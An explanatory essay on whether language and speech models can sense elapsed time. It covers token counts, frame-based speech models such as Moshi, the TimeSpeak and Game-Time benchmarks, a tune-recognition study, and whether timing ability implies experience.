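Psychologists often use the idea of an internal clock to explain how people judge intervals. *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abbood, Fu and Collier, 2026) mentions the best-known version, Scalar Timing Theory, in which a pacemaker in the brain gives off regular pulses and an accumulator counts them during an interval. The brain then compares the total with remembered counts to reach a judgment, such as "about as long as a song".

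Tokens are somewhat like the pacemaker's pulses. They accumulate in a model's context, and what the model learned in training could supply the memory that converts a count into minutes. But a person's pacemaker keeps running while they sit in a waiting room, whereas a text model produces no tokens while it waits for a user, so an hour of waiting adds nothing to its count.

A token count is more like the reading on a car's odometer. A driver who has covered 100 kilometres has driven for one hour at 100 kilometres per hour, or two hours at 50. The distance gives the time only if the speed is steady and the driver knows what it is. Human pacemakers aren't perfectly steady either, but they don't vary as much as a model's token speed, which can rise 14-fold when someone buys a faster service.

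### Models that hear silence

Some speech models receive input at a fixed rate, even during silence. Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time, divides sound into 12.5 frames per second. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) explains that at every frame Moshi handles one set of tokens for the user's audio, one for its own audio and one for its text. Speech needs far fewer text tokens than audio frames, so most of the text positions contain only padding. Ten seconds of silence add 125 frames to the sequence, so the same words spoken after a longer pause leave the model in a different state, and the argument about identical text no longer applies.

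Whether the number of frames matches real time depends on the rate at which frames enter the sequence, not on how fast the computer calculates them. *ReFrame* (2026), a method for saving computation during silences, prepares silent frames in advance but keeps them in a queue to hold the model's output at its fixed rate, so the number of frames can still match real time.

Thinking Machines claims that its model, TML-Interaction-Small, has "a direct sense of elapsed time". The model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output, according to the company's *Interaction Models* (May 2026). Silence stays in its context, so a four-second pause is 20 of these short turns. The company gives timing a user's one-mile run as an example of what ordinary turn-based systems can't do accurately. ChatGPT's voice mode answered the same request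 with an invented time.

Thinking Machines tested whether models can speak at set times with an internal benchmark called TimeSpeak. One example asks the model to remind the user to breathe in and out every four seconds. A language model grades each response, which counts only if its content and timing are both right. *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a technical blog post, reports that TML-Interaction-Small scored 64.7% and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0, at its minimal reasoning setting, scored 4.3%.

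The first score is good evidence that the model can time some short intervals, though it failed on about a third of the test. The gap to OpenAI's model is less informative because a turn-based model normally speaks only after the user has spoken, so it would fail to give a reminder every four seconds even if it could time the intervals perfectly. TimeSpeak also tests when a model speaks, not whether it can say afterward how long a run took. An hour would be much harder to time than four seconds, since it amounts to 18,000 short turns, and Thinking Machines says that very long sessions still require careful management of the context. If the software drops old turns, the model can no longer count them.

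*Game-Time* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, September 2025), an outside test, shows that a steady input isn't enough. It tested five speech systems, including Moshi, GPT-realtime and Gemini-Live, on 1,475 spoken instructions. Just over half included a demand about timing, such as counting from one to ten within ten seconds. The systems could speed up or slow down to some extent, but they failed when they had to stay silent for a set number of seconds before replying. Moshi has the regular frames it would need to count out a silence, but it also had trouble with simple instructions that involved no timing, so the result doesn't show whether counting was the problem.

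A model can also process sound without developing a fixed scale for durations. Abbood, Fu and Collier tested 21 models that accept audio on well-known tunes such as "Happy Birthday", played with every note equally long. People typically recognise such tunes when each note lasts between 160 and 1,280 milliseconds. When the notes are longer, people hear each one but lose the melody. Most of the models did no better than guessing even at normal speed. Seven did well enough to stay in the study once the prompt included labelled recordings of the tunes. At first, most of these seven did best at about the same speeds as people.

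That similarity came from the prompt. When Abbood and colleagues changed the speed of the example recordings, the speed at which the models did best shifted too, and they recognised tunes reliably only close to the speed of the examples. Even with written notes, most models got worse as the notes became longer. This is only indirect evidence about a sense of duration, because recognising a tune isn't the same as judging how long it lasted. But it suggests that what looks like a human limit of time perception can depend on the examples a model has just heard.

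To test whether a speech model counts frames, researchers could feed it sound at half the usual frame rate, without telling it, and ask it to speak after 10 seconds. If it counts frames, it should speak after 20 seconds. A network delay that holds frames back might cause the same mistake in ordinary use.

### Judging a duration and experiencing one

Even a speech model that timed ten seconds perfectly might not experience them. Wang and colleagues follow psychology in defining time perception as the subjective experience of time, distinct from clock time. But they measured choices between two replies, the lengths of answers, and moves in a game. Those results are evidence about judgment and behaviour, and a system could produce them whether or not it experienced anything.

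Wang and colleagues suggest that tokens might map onto "continuous temporal experience", and they describe a model between messages as existing in "temporal isolation". Garikaparthi is more sceptical, saying that models have learned facts about durations but lack the "experiential grounding" that people acquire by acting, waiting and seeing what happens. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko avoid the question by testing agents with all their tools and not treating the agents' reports about time as evidence of an internal clock. These are short remarks in experimental papers, and none is a developed philosophical position.

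We can't use errors in estimating time to decide between these views, because how accurately something measures time doesn't show whether it experiences time. A stopwatch measures an interval almost perfectly and presumably experiences nothing. Someone absorbed in a film may think that one hour has passed when it has been two, even though she was conscious throughout.

Psychologists also disagree about what makes up human time perception. Abbood and colleagues contrast the pacemaker with a Gestalt account, in which the mind groups successive sounds into a whole, such as a melody, unless they are too far apart. Someone looking for temporal experience in a model would look for a steady internal count under the pacemaker theory, and for a limited span within which separate events belong together under the Gestalt theory. A text model has no obvious counterpart to that limit, because it can draw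 on its whole context at once.

The question is even harder to answer for text models because runs of different lengths can produce identical text. Suppose a model has experiences while it writes, and a slow machine takes five times as long as a fast one to produce the same reply. The model goes through the same internal states in the same order on both machines. If asked how long the work had felt, it would have the same answers to give after either run, even if the slower one had felt five times as long.
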